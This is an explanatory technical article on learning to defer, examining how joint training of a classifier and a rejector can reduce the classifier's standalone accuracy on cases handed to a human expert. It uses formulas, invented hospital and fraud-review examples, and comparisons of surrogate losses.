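# Lost standalone accuracy in classifiers trained to defer to a particular expert

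## What is a classifier trained to defer, and which of its accuracies can be lost?

Learning to defer is a machine learning technique for dividing decisions between a model and a human expert. Training produces a classifier, which assigns each case to one of a fixed set of categories, and a rejector, which decides whether the classifier or the expert answers each case. Researchers mostly intend it for places such as hospitals, fraud departments and content moderation teams, where people cannot review every case and a model working alone would make mistakes that a person would catch. This training can leave the classifier inaccurate on the cases the expert handles. As long as the expert keeps handling them, the weakness causes no errors and nobody has a reason to look for it.

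Suppose a hospital wants a yes or no on pneumonia for every chest X-ray. Call the image x, the true answer y, the classifier's answer h(x) and the radiologist's answer m. The rejector r(x) takes the value 0 when the classifier answers and 1 when the radiologist does. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, who had X-ray triage in mind as one use, wrote the expected error of the whole arrangement as

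$$L(h,r)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbf{1}[h(x)\neq y]\,\mathbf{1}[r(x)=0]\;+\;\mathbf{1}[m\neq y]\,\mathbf{1}[r(x)=1]\,\big]$$

where **1**[·] equals 1 if the statement inside it holds and 0 if it does not. This is the system loss. On a kept case, one with r = 0, the system pays for the classifier's mistakes. On a deferred case, one with r = 1, it pays for the radiologist's. Some versions add a fee for each call on the expert's time. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, start from the same formula and again use a radiologist as the example, so the basic set-up has hardly moved in six years.

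For each image, the best possible rejector compares the probability that the radiologist is right with the probability that the classifier is right, and defers when the radiologist's is at least as high. Deferring can help even if the radiologist is no better on average. Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022) note in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* that a radiologist may have the patient's medical records while the model has only the image.

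When r(x) = 1, the first term of the system loss is zero whatever h(x) is, so the classifier's answer doesn't affect the loss. Charusaie and colleagues make this plain in their notation. They treat "defer" as one extra label beside the real ones, and they note that when the predictor picks it, the classifier's own answer is "left unspecified", so they fill in label 1 as a dummy. A network trained this way still scores every real label, so an operator can always switch deferral off by ignoring the score for deferring and taking the label with the highest remaining score. But on inputs the network would have deferred, the system loss does not reward it for getting that label right.

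### Joint and staged training

The idea of a classifier that sometimes declines to answer is much older than learning to defer. *AI, Meet Human* (2024), a survey of systems in which people and models share decisions, traces it to C. K. Chow's work on classification with a reject option. In that framework, declining usually incurs a fixed penalty, regardless of who handles the case afterwards.

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, objected to the fixed penalty for deferring and gave learning to defer its name. Their example is a melanoma detector that is unreliable on non-pigmented melanoma. With a fixed penalty, the model would pass those cases to the doctor, but it should answer them itself if the doctor is even worse at them. They therefore replaced the fixed penalty with the human decision-maker's actual loss on each case, and showed that the older framework is the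 special case where that loss is constant.

There are two ways to fit the pair, and the lost accuracy is a worry about only one of them. Staged training finds the classifier first, with no regard to the expert, and then fits a rejector around it:

$$\hat h=\arg\min_{h}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[h(x)\neq y]\big],\qquad \hat r=\arg\min_{r}\ L(\hat h,r)$$

Joint training minimises L(h, r) over h and r together, so the expert's strengths shape what the classifier learns. Terminology varies. Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, call the staged version "fixed", while *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) uses "single-stage" and "two-stage" learning. Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, study the same system loss under the name "triage".

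Staged training is the obvious approach. In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) estimated the algorithm's error and the human's error on each medical case to decide which cases a hospital should give to the algorithm. According to Mozannar and Sontag, the classifier in that approach learns its task without taking the expert into account.

The argument for joint training depends on the classifier being too limited to fit all the data. Mozannar and Sontag give a toy example in which the data fall into two groups and the classifier can only draw a straight boundary. No straight boundary can separate the classes in the larger group, but the expert is perfect on that group. Staged training looks for the line with the lowest average error over all the data, which will probably fit neither group well. Joint training can fit the classifier to the smaller group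 and let the rejector send the larger one to the expert. This makes the system as a whole better, but the classifier is unsuitable for use alone because it wasn't fit to the larger group.

Wilder and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on sorting galaxy images into five classes and finding breast cancer metastases in slides of lymph node tissue. They measured classification errors plus the cost of consulting people. For their simplest models on the galaxy task, joint training cut this total by 21 to 73 per cent, depending on the cost of a consultation. For the deeper models on the slides, the reduction was around 2 per cent or nothing. On the slides, the joint model made no errors in a small region of the data that held most of the pathologists' mistakes, but it made more errors than the fixed model in a region where the pathologists were almost never wrong. With only 127 slides,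 the details are weak evidence, but the overall pattern matches the toy example.

The usual training methods can't minimise a count of errors directly, so for joint training engineers minimise a smooth stand-in called a surrogate loss. Mozannar and Sontag introduced the first surrogate for this problem whose ideal minimiser was proved to minimise the system loss too. Several others have followed, and they do not all treat deferred cases the same way.

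### Four accuracies and a worked example

"How accurate is it?" has several answers for a system like this. Write c for coverage, the share of cases the classifier keeps. Let A_kept be the classifier's accuracy on the kept cases and A_def its accuracy on the deferred cases, which an evaluator can find only by making it answer cases it would never answer in service. Let E_def be the expert's accuracy on those same deferred cases. Then

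$$\text{system accuracy}=c\,A_{\text{kept}}+(1-c)\,E_{\text{def}}$$

$$\text{standalone accuracy}=c\,A_{\text{kept}}+(1-c)\,A_{\text{def}}$$

Standalone accuracy is the classifier's accuracy on all cases with deferral switched off. It is the average of the classifier's accuracies on the cases it would keep and the cases it would defer, weighted by coverage c, the fraction it keeps. If the expert is unavailable and the classifier has to answer every case, accuracy drops by (1 − c)(E_def − A_def), where E_def and A_def are the expert's and the classifier's accuracies on the deferred cases.

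This example uses invented numbers to show how much these accuracies can differ. The hospital has 1,000 X-rays. The rejector keeps 600 for the classifier and sends 400 to the radiologist, who gets 380 right. The table compares a jointly trained classifier with one of the same size trained alone on the same images. Both use the same routing.

| | Trained jointly | Trained alone |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 600 kept cases | 570 (95%) | 555 (92.5%) |
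| Right on the 400 deferred cases, if it had to answer | 240 (60%) | 345 (86.25%) |
| System accuracy, with the radiologist | 95% | 93.5% |
| Standalone accuracy, without the radiologist | 81% | 90% |

The jointly trained classifier is the better choice while deferral is on. It is more accurate on the cases it keeps, and the system as a whole makes 50 mistakes instead of 65. With deferral off, it makes 190 mistakes, compared with 100 for the other classifier. Joint training produced 15 more correct answers on the kept cases and 105 fewer on the deferred ones, but that loss doesn't affect the system's results as long as the radiologist handles the deferred cases.

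The lost skill in this example is 26.25 percentage points, the gap on the deferred cases between the 86.25% accuracy of the classifier trained alone and the joint classifier's 60%. Only a comparison with a similar classifier on the same cases isolates the effect of the expert's presence. The gap between the joint classifier's 95% on kept cases and its 60% on deferred cases doesn't isolate that effect, because rejectors tend to send away cases that are hard for the classifier, so some difference is normal. Even the classifier trained alone does 6.25 points worse on the deferred X-rays than on the kept ones.

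The example is slightly unfair to staged training because it makes the classifier trained alone use routing that suits the other classifier. A proper staged system would fit its own rejector, and if the fit went well, it would reach at least 93.5% and perhaps close part of the gap to 95%.

Published results often leave out the classifier's standalone accuracy. For a test on CIFAR10H, a set of small photographs with labels from crowd workers, Mozannar and Sontag report a system accuracy of 96.29%, coverage of 51.67% and 99.2% accuracy on the kept cases. These figures are suited to judging the system, but they put almost no limit on standalone accuracy, which could lie anywhere from about 51%, if the classifier were wrong on every deferred photograph, to nearly 100%. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) does report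 the classifier's own accuracy next to the system's, along with the accuracy of a classifier trained with no experts.

That comparison still needs care, because low standalone accuracy can also come from underfitting, where the classifier has learned its task less well than its size and the data would allow. Some ways of training to defer cause this. Underfitting lowers both A_kept and A_def, whereas lost skill lowers A_def while A_kept holds steady or rises. In stale routing, the classifier itself may be sound, but the rejector still sends cases according to the abilities of an expert who has changed or gone.

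### The objection from fraud review

Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) make the practical complaint most directly in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*. Several of them worked at Feedzai, a fraud detection company, and their running example is an online payments business where a model screens thousands of purchases a day. Human analysts can review only a small fraction, say 5%, and they get the most difficult ones.

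Joint training, they argue, makes the classifier "useless" on the cases it is likely to defer, because it gets no training signal from them. They say this makes the system brittle, because if the analysts are temporarily unavailable, the model has to decide purchases it never properly learned to judge. They add that the model can no longer advise the analysts. In fraud review, the analyst often sees the model's score and weighs it with the other information on the screen, but the score is not worth showing if the classifier has specialised in other purchases.

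This argument is based on how the training works, without an experiment to measure how much accuracy is lost, and "useless" goes further than the reasoning supports. A classifier that isn't rewarded for getting deferred cases right may still do tolerably on them, because much of what it learns from the cases it keeps also applies to those it defers. How much applies depends on the task and the training loss, and has to be measured.

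The fraud example also raises less concern about brittleness. With 5% of purchases deferred, the formula above limits the drop in overall accuracy to five percentage points, even if the analysts are always right and the classifier is always wrong on those purchases. In the invented hospital, where the radiologist takes 40% of the images, the drop is 14 points. A five-point drop could still be expensive, because the deferred purchases are the hardest ones and missing a fraud doesn't cost the same as wrongly blocking a customer.

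The complaint about advice does not shrink in this way, and it seems the stronger of the two. An analyst sees only deferred cases, so only A_def matters to the analyst, however small a share of all cases those are. The harm can also occur even when no expert is out sick. If the hospital showed its radiologist the classifier's opinion on each of the 400 deferred X-rays, the jointly trained classifier would be wrong on 160 of them and the classifier trained alone on 55.

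Leitão and colleagues suggest going back to training the classifier first and the assignment of cases afterwards. They credit the initial idea to Madras and colleagues, who had remarked in passing that blocking part of the training signal between rejector and classifier lets the classifier remain a good predictor on its own, but who showed no results for that variant. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), from the same company, repeat the objection to joint learning in a later paper, *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*. They call joint learning unsuitable for real-world use because the system would be highly susceptible to changes in who is available, and they train the classifier separately from the model of the experts.

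Much of the field still assumes the opposite, that each expert remains available when the system is in use. Montreuil and colleagues list this assumption among their limitations.

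## Why would a classifier stop learning the cases its expert handles?

The system loss doesn't depend on the classifier's answers on deferred cases, so two classifiers that agree on every kept case have the same system loss under the same rejector. Their standalone accuracies can still differ by as much as 1 − c, the share of cases deferred. In the invented hospital, the jointly trained classifier was right on 570 of the 600 X-rays it kept. The system's accuracy would have been 95% whether the classifier got every deferred image wrong, for a standalone accuracy of 57%, or every one right, for 97%.

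This happens when training minimises the plain count of errors, just as it does with smooth surrogate losses. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, minimise that count exactly for classifiers and rejectors that each have one straight boundary. Even an exact solver can return a classifier that is right or wrong on a deferred case, because neither answer adds to the count.

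So the objective allows the classifier's accuracy on deferred cases to be low but doesn't require it. How accurate a real classifier is on those cases depends mainly on whether learning them interferes with learning the cases it keeps.

### With unlimited capacity and data, nothing need be lost

Mozannar and Sontag work out which pair minimises the system loss if h and r can be any functions at all and the true probabilities are known. Write η_y(x) for the probability that the right label is y, given the input x. Their Proposition 2 gives the pair

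$$h^{B}(x)=\arg\max_{y}\ \eta_y(x),\qquad r^{B}(x)=\mathbf{1}\Big[\max_{y}\eta_y(x)\le \mathbb{P}(m=y\mid x)\Big]$$

The classifier h^B is the Bayes classifier, which picks the most probable label for each input, so no classifier working from x alone can be more accurate. The expert's answer m appears in the rejector's formula but not in the classifier's, so the classifier that is most accurate on its own is also a best classifier for the team.

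The proof handles each input separately. If the classifier has to answer at input x, its best choice is the most probable label, and that choice doesn't affect its answers at other inputs. Mou and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a radiologist who tires during a shift, where the ideal classifier stays the same and only the ideal rejector changes over time.

Proposition 2 offers only limited reassurance, because any classifier that matches h^B on the kept cases reaches the same minimum, whatever it does on the deferred ones. A fully skilled classifier is therefore one of many optimal classifiers, and minimising the system loss does not favour it over the others.

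The proof also requires the answers at different inputs to be independent. In a real model, one set of parameters produces all the answers, so changing those parameters to improve one answer can make another worse. A model with enough capacity (the range of functions it can represent) can avoid most of these conflicts, but a small model can't.

### Four points and one threshold

The smallest example of a conflict has four inputs. Suppose 100 cases are split among x = 1, 2, 3 and 4, with 40 at each of the first two points and 10 at each of the last two. The labels at the four points are −, +, − and +, in that order. The classifier predicts + above a single threshold and − below it. The expert is always right at x = 1 and x = 2 but guesses at x = 3 and x = 4, where half the guesses are right. The rejector can decide separately at each point whether to defer to the expert.

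| Threshold | Points the classifier gets right | Standalone accuracy | System accuracy with the best routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2, 4 | 50% | 95% |
| 1.5 | 1, 2, 4 | 90% | 95% |
| 2.5 | 1, 4 | 50% | 95% |
| 3.5 | 1, 3, 4 | 60% | 100% |
| 4.5 | 1, 3 | 50% | 95% |

Trained alone, the classifier learns a threshold of 1.5. This threshold misclassifies the 10 cases at x = 3, but every other threshold misclassifies more. Adding the expert then helps a little, because the rejector sends the cases at x = 3 to the expert, who gets about 5 of the 10 right.

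When trained for the team, the classifier moves to 3.5. It now answers x = 3 and x = 4 perfectly, and the expert answers the other two points perfectly, so the system makes no mistakes. However, the classifier is now wrong on all 40 cases at x = 2. Its accuracy on the 80 deferred cases is 50%, against 100% for the classifier trained alone, so the lost skill is 50 percentage points. If deferral is switched off, the system's accuracy falls from 100% to 60%.

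The team's accuracy rose 5 points and the classifier's accuracy on its own fell 30, but the system loss reflects only the team's gain. Training would have given up the same 30 points for a gain of half a point. In the last column of the table, where this expert is present, thresholds of 1.5 and 0.5 both give a system accuracy of 95%, though one classifier is right 90% of the time alone and the other does no better than chance.

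A classifier with more capacity can choose its label at each point freely, so it can fit all four points at once and the conflict disappears. But the system's accuracy still doesn't depend on how the classifier labels the deferred points. If the rejector still defers x = 1 and x = 2, the classifier can label those two points in four ways, with standalone accuracies of 100%, 60%, 60% and 20%, and the system is perfect in all four cases.

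Whether a classifier loses standalone accuracy depends on the expert's strengths as much as on the classifier's capacity. If the expert's strengths in the single-threshold example are swapped, so that the expert is perfect at x = 3 and x = 4 and guesses at the other two points, the best threshold for the team is 1.5. The classifier would have chosen the same threshold alone, so it loses no standalone accuracy. A classifier risks losing accuracy when the expert is good at cases it would otherwise have used its capacity to learn, but not when the expert covers its existing weak spots.

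Charusaie and colleagues use a similar construction to prove a lower bound on how much joint training can gain. For any class of classifiers with limited capacity, they choose labelled inputs such that the best classifier in the class gets all but one right. The inputs have almost equal weight. The expert is right on the slightly heaviest one and wrong on the slightly lightest. A classifier trained alone gets the lightest input wrong, and deferring can't correct the mistake because the expert is wrong there too. Joint training instead produces a classifier that gets the heaviest input wrong and leaves it to the expert, so the system makes no errors. The classifier's standalone accuracy hardly changes, because the two inputs have nearly the same weight. Limited capacity is therefore enough to make specialising worthwhile, but how much standalone accuracy is lost depends on how common the abandoned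 cases are.

### Two groups and a straight line

Mozannar and Sontag's toy example has the same structure in a more realistic form, with an expert who is perfect on the larger of two groups. They tested the idea on 200 randomly generated datasets, using linear classifiers and rejectors and an expert who was as good as possible on one group. Their joint method beat staged training by an average of 6.39 points of system accuracy. It also matched a reference system whose classifier had trained only on the other group, so a classifier that had never seen cases from the expert's group was as good for the team as any they found. The version of the joint method that achieved this gave no training weight to cases the expert gets right, while versions that gave them some weight only matched staged training.

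A classifier can stop learning these cases even if the expert is unskilled. Mozannar and colleagues construct an example in which the correct label is positive only if an input passes two linear tests, and the expert labels every input negative. The rejector applies one test and sends the inputs that fail it to the expert, who is correct on all of them. The classifier applies the other test to the rest, and the combined system makes no errors. Used alone, the classifier wrongly accepts inputs that pass its own test but fail the rejector's. A single classifier would have had to learn both tests, but here the rejector has learned one of them.

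They use this construction to show that finding the best pair is computationally hard. Under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no fast algorithm can reliably find a linear pair noticeably better than guessing, even when a perfect one exists. So these examples show what the system loss rewards, but an actual training run may stop well short of that, and how far it goes depends partly on the surrogate loss.

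Wilder and colleagues, whose simplest models gained most from joint training, also varied the size of their networks. In one family of their two-layer models for lymph node slides, joint and staged training tied when the networks had 50 hidden units, but with 20 units, joint training reduced the total cost by up to 15 per cent. When a missed cancer counted twice as much as a false alarm, joint training also did up to 10 per cent better in the larger networks where it had previously tied. They argue that a model that must make some errors benefits from choosing which ones, and that the choice matters more when some errors are more serious. These results show when specialising helps the system, but they don't measure how much skill the classifier lost by doing so.

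### When is the best standalone model wrong for the team?

The threshold example jumps from one solution to another, but most models change smoothly as their parameters change. Okati and colleagues give a general condition for these models. They start with the model that is best under full automation (no deferral) and add the best possible rejector, which defers the cases where the model's expected loss exceeds the human's by the widest margin, up to a limit on the humans' workload. By their Proposition 4, this model is suboptimal for the team if its average gradient over the deferred cases is not zero.

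The gradient of the loss on a case is the direction in which a small change of the parameters θ would increase that loss fastest. At the best standalone model, the gradients over all cases must balance, or a small change would improve it. Splitting the cases into kept (K) and deferred (D) gives

$$\underbrace{\int_{K}\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\,\ell\big]\,dP}_{g_K}\;+\;\underbrace{\int_{D}\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\,\ell\big]\,dP}_{g_D}\;=\;0$$

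If g_D is not zero, then g_K = −g_D isn't zero either, so the standalone optimum is a compromise between kept and deferred cases, whose gradients point in opposite directions. Once people handle the deferred cases, only the gradient from the kept cases counts in the system loss. A small step of size α along −g_K lowers the loss on kept cases by about α‖g_K‖². This improves the team, so the standalone optimum can't have been the best model for it. Refitting the rejector afterwards can only help further.

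Because the two gradients are exactly opposite, the same step raises the loss on the deferred cases by about the same amount, α‖g_K‖². For a very small step the two changes cancel, so the first bit of specialisation leaves the standalone loss almost flat, as it must be near its minimum. As the model moves further from that minimum, the loss on deferred cases starts to rise faster than the loss on kept cases falls, but the system loss does not reflect this.

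When the condition fails, g_D is zero. This happens if the model already fits every deferred case as well as possible, so that each has zero gradient. A model with ample capacity can reach this point, which agrees with Proposition 2 of Mozannar and Sontag. It can also happen by accident, if the gradients of the deferred cases cancel out. When the condition holds, it guarantees that a better model for the team exists, but not that the team's gain or the loss in standalone accuracy is large.

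Okati and colleagues also show that any model, however it was trained, is suboptimal for the team if the average gradient over the cases it keeps is not zero. This condition does not apply to the deferred cases. The researchers' training procedure accordingly picks the cases to defer, updates the model on the kept cases alone, and repeats. A case deferred early on has no direct influence on the next update, so if the model gets worse at it, there is a stronger reason to defer it again.

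An artificial regression task illustrates the theory. The true curve switches between a steep S-shape and a shallow one across four regions, but the model can fit only one S-shape. The noise in the human predictions differs by region. The model trained for full automation has moderate errors everywhere, with an average squared loss of 0.0053, and the best routing of cases between it and the humans lowers the system's loss to 0.0020. The model trained with deferral is very accurate in some regions and very poor in the others, which go to people, and the system's loss falls to 0.0009. But the loss rises to 0.0031 when this specialised model is used with the routing designed for the other model, so its advantage depends on receiving the cases it was trained for, even when humans still handle the rest.

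### Too little data

A shortage of data can force the same choice as a shortage of capacity. Wilder and colleagues point out that with enough data, one could train a model complex enough to recover the truth everywhere, so it wouldn't need to specialise. With limited data, engineers have to keep the model simple to prevent it from memorising the training set, and a simple model must fit some cases badly.

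Staged training can do better than joint training when the scarce data are the expert's answers. Joint training needs the expert's answer on each training case, and experts have usually answered only a fraction of them. Staged training can fit the classifier on all the labelled cases and use the expert's answers only for the rejector. Charusaie and colleagues prove that this can give staged training a better error guarantee if the Bayes classifier is within the model's capacity. In their test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, staged training beat joint training when the expert had labelled only a small share of the images.

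Mozannar and Sontag got the opposite result on the same photographs, but with the simulated expert's answers available for every training image. With 2,000 images, their joint method reached a system accuracy of 70.12%, against 62.33% for staged training. They attribute the difference to the staged system having to train two networks instead of one, so it isn't good evidence that specialising helped. Together, the results suggest that a team with plenty of ordinary labels and few expert answers has little reason to give up standalone skill, even if it only cares about system accuracy.

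### Skill given up and skill never available

Some of the drop in accuracy when an expert leaves has nothing to do with joint training. Let A°_def be the accuracy, on the deferred cases, of a comparable classifier trained without the expert. The expert's lead over the jointly trained classifier on those cases then splits in two:

$$E_{\text{def}}-A_{\text{def}}=\big(E_{\text{def}}-A^{\circ}_{\text{def}}\big)+\big(A^{\circ}_{\text{def}}-A_{\text{def}}\big)$$

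The first bracket is the lead that the expert would have had over any classifier of that kind, and the second is the lost skill. In the invented hospital, the radiologist's 35-point lead consists of 8.75 points from the first bracket and 26.25 points of lost skill. In the four-point example, the first bracket is zero, so all 50 points are lost skill.

An artificial dataset that Charusaie and colleagues use for another purpose shows the reverse. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Above 0.3 the label is always 1, and below 0.3 it is random, with both labels equally likely, but the human always predicts it correctly. When the human handles every input below 0.3, the system makes no errors. Without the human, accuracy drops to 85%, because the classifier has to guess on the 30% of inputs below 0.3. Training it differently would not have helped, since the input holds no information about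 those labels.

Mozannar and Sontag's larger group contains both kinds of difficulty. In one cluster, the classes have a complicated curved boundary, which a more flexible classifier could learn from enough data. In the other, the classes overlap, and the expert separates them using side information that the classifier never receives. A linear classifier trained alone would do poorly on both clusters, so one trained to work with the expert has fairly little accuracy to lose there. The threshold in the four-point example had far more to lose, because it classified all the expert's cases correctly before it specialised.

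More capacity and data can shrink an expert's lead but may not eliminate it. An expert who sees only what the classifier sees can't beat the Bayes classifier, because the expert's chance of being right is an average of the label probabilities and can't exceed the largest of them. Mou and colleagues note that an expert with side information can beat it. Even with unlimited capacity and data, it would therefore be worth deferring some cases to a radiologist who has patient records the classifier doesn't see.

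The classifier may still have partial skill worth keeping on the cases its expert handles. Suppose that, for some patients, a classifier using only the image could make a yes-or-no diagnosis with 70% accuracy, while a radiologist who also has the records is right 95% of the time. If the system defers these patients to the radiologist, its loss is the same whether the classifier would have been right on 70% of them or 30%. If the radiologist leaves, accuracy on these patients falls by 25 percentage points with the 70% classifier and by 65 with the 30% classifier.

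## Does the choice of training loss decide whether the skill survives?

The surrogate losses available for joint training differ in how much they train the classifier on cases the expert gets right. Some train it on those cases at full strength, while others barely train it on them. Two classifiers of the same size, trained on the same data with the same expert, can therefore end up with different standalone accuracies.

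Let p be the probability that the classifier gives to the true label, counting only the real labels. A classifier trained alone usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, −log p. As p rises, this loss falls at the rate 1/p. We call this rate the pull on p. At p = 0.5, the pull is 2. A case with a weak pull has little influence on the classifier when other cases have a stronger pull in another direction.

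### Blending the two answers

Wilder and colleagues train on a mixture of the human's answer and the classifier's. A query policy, their version of the rejector, computes a weight q between 0 and 1 for the human, and the classifier gets the remaining 1 − q. The loss applies to this blended answer, with an extra charge for consulting the human. If it is cross-entropy and the human is right, the blend gives the true label a probability of q + (1 − q)p. Leaving out the charge, which doesn't involve p, the loss and the pull are

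$$-\log\big(q+(1-q)p\big),\qquad \text{pull}=\frac{1-q}{q+(1-q)p}$$

At p = 0.5, the pull is 2 when q = 0 but only about 0.105 when q = 0.9. When the policy relies this heavily on a human who is right, the case has one nineteenth of the pull on the classifier that it would have in ordinary training. Wilder and colleagues intended this. They point out that the loss depends only weakly on the classifier's prediction when q is close to 1, so the classifier can focus on other cases.

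But the pull is weak only when the human is right. When the human is wrong, the blend gives the true label a probability of (1 − q)p, and the loss splits into −log(1 − q) − log p, so the pull is again 1/p, whatever the value of q. If the human is right in 95% of cases of some kind, with q = 0.9 and p = 0.5, the average pull is about 0.2, and half of it comes from the 5% of cases the human gets wrong. With this loss, the classifier therefore gets the weakest training signal from a human who never makes mistakes.

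### Deferral as one more label

The cross-entropy loss of Mozannar and Sontag works differently. The network gives a score to each real label and one to deferral, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Write s_y for the probability of label y in this larger set, and reuse q for the probability of deferral. With true label y and expert's answer m, the loss is

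$$L_{CE}=-\log s_y-\mathbf{1}[m=y]\,\log q$$

If the expert is wrong, only the first term counts. If the expert is right, the network has to assign probability to both the true label and deferral.

To find the best probabilities for one input, let η_y be the chance that label y is correct and a the chance that the expert is right. The expected loss is

$$-\sum_y \eta_y\log s_y-a\log q$$

Because the probabilities must add up to 1, a sum of this form is smallest when each probability is proportional to the number in front of its logarithm. Those numbers add up to 1 + a, so

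$$s_y=\frac{\eta_y}{1+a},\qquad q=\frac{a}{1+a}$$

Suppose two labels have chances of 0.6 and 0.4, and the expert is right 90% of the time. The best probabilities are 0.316 and 0.211 for the labels and 0.474 for deferral, so the system sends the case to the expert. The two labels are still in the right order, so with deferral switched off the classifier would choose the first one, as the best standalone classifier would. The gap between them has shrunk from 0.2 to about 0.105, which could mislead anyone who reads the raw outputs as confidence. Dividing each label's probability by the sum of the two gives back 0.6 and 0.4.

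The order survives because this loss contains the ordinary one. The probability s_y equals (1 − q)p, so when y is the true label

$$L_{CE}=\underbrace{-\log p}_{\text{ordinary cross-entropy}}\;+\;\underbrace{\big(-\log(1-q)-\mathbf{1}[m=y]\log q\big)}_{\text{deferral only}}$$

The expert's answer appears only in the part of the loss that depends on q. At any given q, the gradient with respect to p has magnitude 1/p on every case, whether or not the expert is right. If the network can set q freely for each input, the classifier learns exactly what it would have learned alone, even though it trains together with the rejector.

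The "one-vs-all" loss, which Verma and Nalisnick proposed in 2022, separates the two parts more directly. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024) gives its formula. The loss treats each label as a separate yes-or-no question and adds one more question for deferral, whether the expert is right. None of the label terms involves the expert. In the example above, its best outputs are 0.6 and 0.4 for the labels and 0.9 for deferral, so it doesn't shrink the gap.

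To Mozannar and colleagues, the fact that the 2020 cross-entropy loss keeps training the classifier on the expert's cases is a fault. They complain that it penalises a model for not fitting the label even when the model defers, and they construct an example where this harms the team. The data fall into four regions:

| Region | Share of cases | True label | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 37.5% | 0 | right |
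| R1 | 25% | 1 | wrong |
| R2 | 12.5% | 0 | wrong |
| R3 | 25% | 2 | wrong |

The model can raise the score of each label in only one region, so it can use label 0 in either R0 or R2. The team does better if the model uses it in R2, because the expert is already right in R0 and the system then makes no errors. But the cross-entropy loss is lower if the model uses label 0 in R0 and guesses in R2.

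On its own, the classifier that suits the team is right on 75% of all cases, because it has to guess among three labels in R0. The one with the lower cross-entropy loss is right on 91.7% on its own, and its team is also right on 91.7%, instead of 100%. In this example, the property that lowers the team's accuracy by 8.3 points also raises the classifier's own accuracy by 16.7 points.

### Turning down the weight on the expert's cases

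Mozannar and Sontag gave their loss an adjustable weight, α, for the cases the expert gets right:

$$L_{CE}^{\alpha}=-\big(\alpha\,\mathbf{1}[m=y]+\mathbf{1}[m\neq y]\big)\log s_y-\mathbf{1}[m=y]\,\log q$$

α multiplies the pull on p only on examples the expert gets right. Setting α to 1 gives the original loss, and setting it to 0 means the classifier learns only from examples the expert gets wrong.

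This can change the classifier abruptly, as in the four-point example from the previous section, where the expert is perfect at x = 1 and x = 2 and guesses at x = 3 and x = 4. If the classifier is equally confident on both sides of its threshold, the loss adds up the weights of the cases it gets wrong. A threshold of 1.5 misclassifies the 10 cases at x = 3, with a total weight of 5 + 5α. A threshold of 3.5 misclassifies the 40 cases at x = 2, with a total weight of 40α. The 3.5 threshold gives the lower loss when α is less than 1/7, so standalone accuracy drops from 90% to 60% as soon as α falls below that value.

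The experiment on 200 random datasets, described earlier, is consistent with this. The joint method beat staged training by 6.39 points (95% confidence interval 3.71 to 9.06) at α = 0, but the lead disappeared at α = 0.5 and 1. Mozannar and Sontag explain that with any weight left on the expert's cases, training still pushed the model to fit them, and a linear model wasn't flexible enough to fit those cases and also adapt to the expert.

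Specialising suits such limited models, but lowering α also helped a much larger network. On CIFAR-10, Mozannar and Sontag simulated experts who were perfect on some of the ten classes and guessed on the rest. System accuracy was never lower at α = 0.5 than at α = 1, and the largest gain was 1.3 points, with an expert who knew nine classes. An engineer who looks only at system accuracy has a reason to lower α. For chest X-rays, Mozannar and Sontag chose the α that gave the best system performance on a validation set. Choosing α this way can lead to a low value without anyone noticing how much standalone accuracy the classifier has lost.

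Their loss is consistent only at α = 1. A surrogate is consistent, or Bayes-consistent, if minimising it over all possible functions also minimises the system loss. To see what goes wrong at other values, let a_y be the chance that the expert is right when the true label is y. The number in front of log s_y in the expected loss changes from η_y to

$$\eta_y\big(1-(1-\alpha)\,a_y\big)$$

while the number for deferral is still a. Lowering α shrinks the label terms but leaves the deferral term alone, so the system defers too often. If one label is correct 90% of the time and the expert is right half the time whatever the label, then at α = 0 the label's number is 0.45 and deferral's is 0.5. The system sends the case to an expert who is right 50% of the time, when its classifier could have been right 90% of the time.

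A low α can also put the labels in the wrong order. Suppose again that the labels have chances of 0.6 and 0.4, but the expert recognises the first label 90% of the time and the second only 20% of the time. The expert is right on 62% of these cases, so deferring is the correct decision. At α = 0, the labels' numbers are 0.06 and 0.32, so the classifier ranks the second label first. If it has to answer alone, it is right 40% of the time instead of 60%. The order is still wrong at α = 0.5, where the numbers are 0.33 and 0.36. Unlimited capacity and data would not help, because the wrong order minimises the loss.

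### A loss that deferral alone can satisfy

The loss that Mozannar and colleagues proposed in 2023 puts the two probabilities inside the same logarithm:

$$L_{RS}=-2\log\big(s_y+\mathbf{1}[m=y]\,q\big)$$

When the expert is right, the new loss is zero whenever s_y and q add up to 1, so it can be zero with q = 1 and no probability on the true label. The 2020 loss would be infinite at that point. Its lowest value on such a case is 2 log 2, about 1.39, reached when the true label and deferral each have a probability of one half. Mozannar and colleagues describe the new loss as giving the learner a choice between fitting the label and deferring, with "no penalty for choosing to do one or the other".

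This turns out to be a loss that the field already had. Substituting s_y = (1 − q)p gives

$$L_{RS}=-2\log\big((1-q)p+\mathbf{1}[m=y]\,q\big)$$

which is twice the blended loss of Wilder and colleagues when consulting the human is free. The routing rules also match. Wilder and colleagues consult the human when q is greater than 1 − q times the classifier's highest probability, which is the same as deferring when deferral scores higher than every label. So everything said above about the pull of the blended loss also holds here, apart from the constant factor of 2.

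The outcome on a given case can then depend on whether the classifier or the rejector learns faster. When the expert is right, the blended loss also falls as q rises, at the rate (1 − p)/(q + (1 − q)p). If p is 0.9 and q is 0.1, the loss falls at a rate of 0.99 as p rises but only 0.11 as q rises. Swapping the values of p and q swaps these rates. A classifier that is already good at a case will probably stay good at it, but if the rejector learns to defer early, the classifier gets little training signal to improve.

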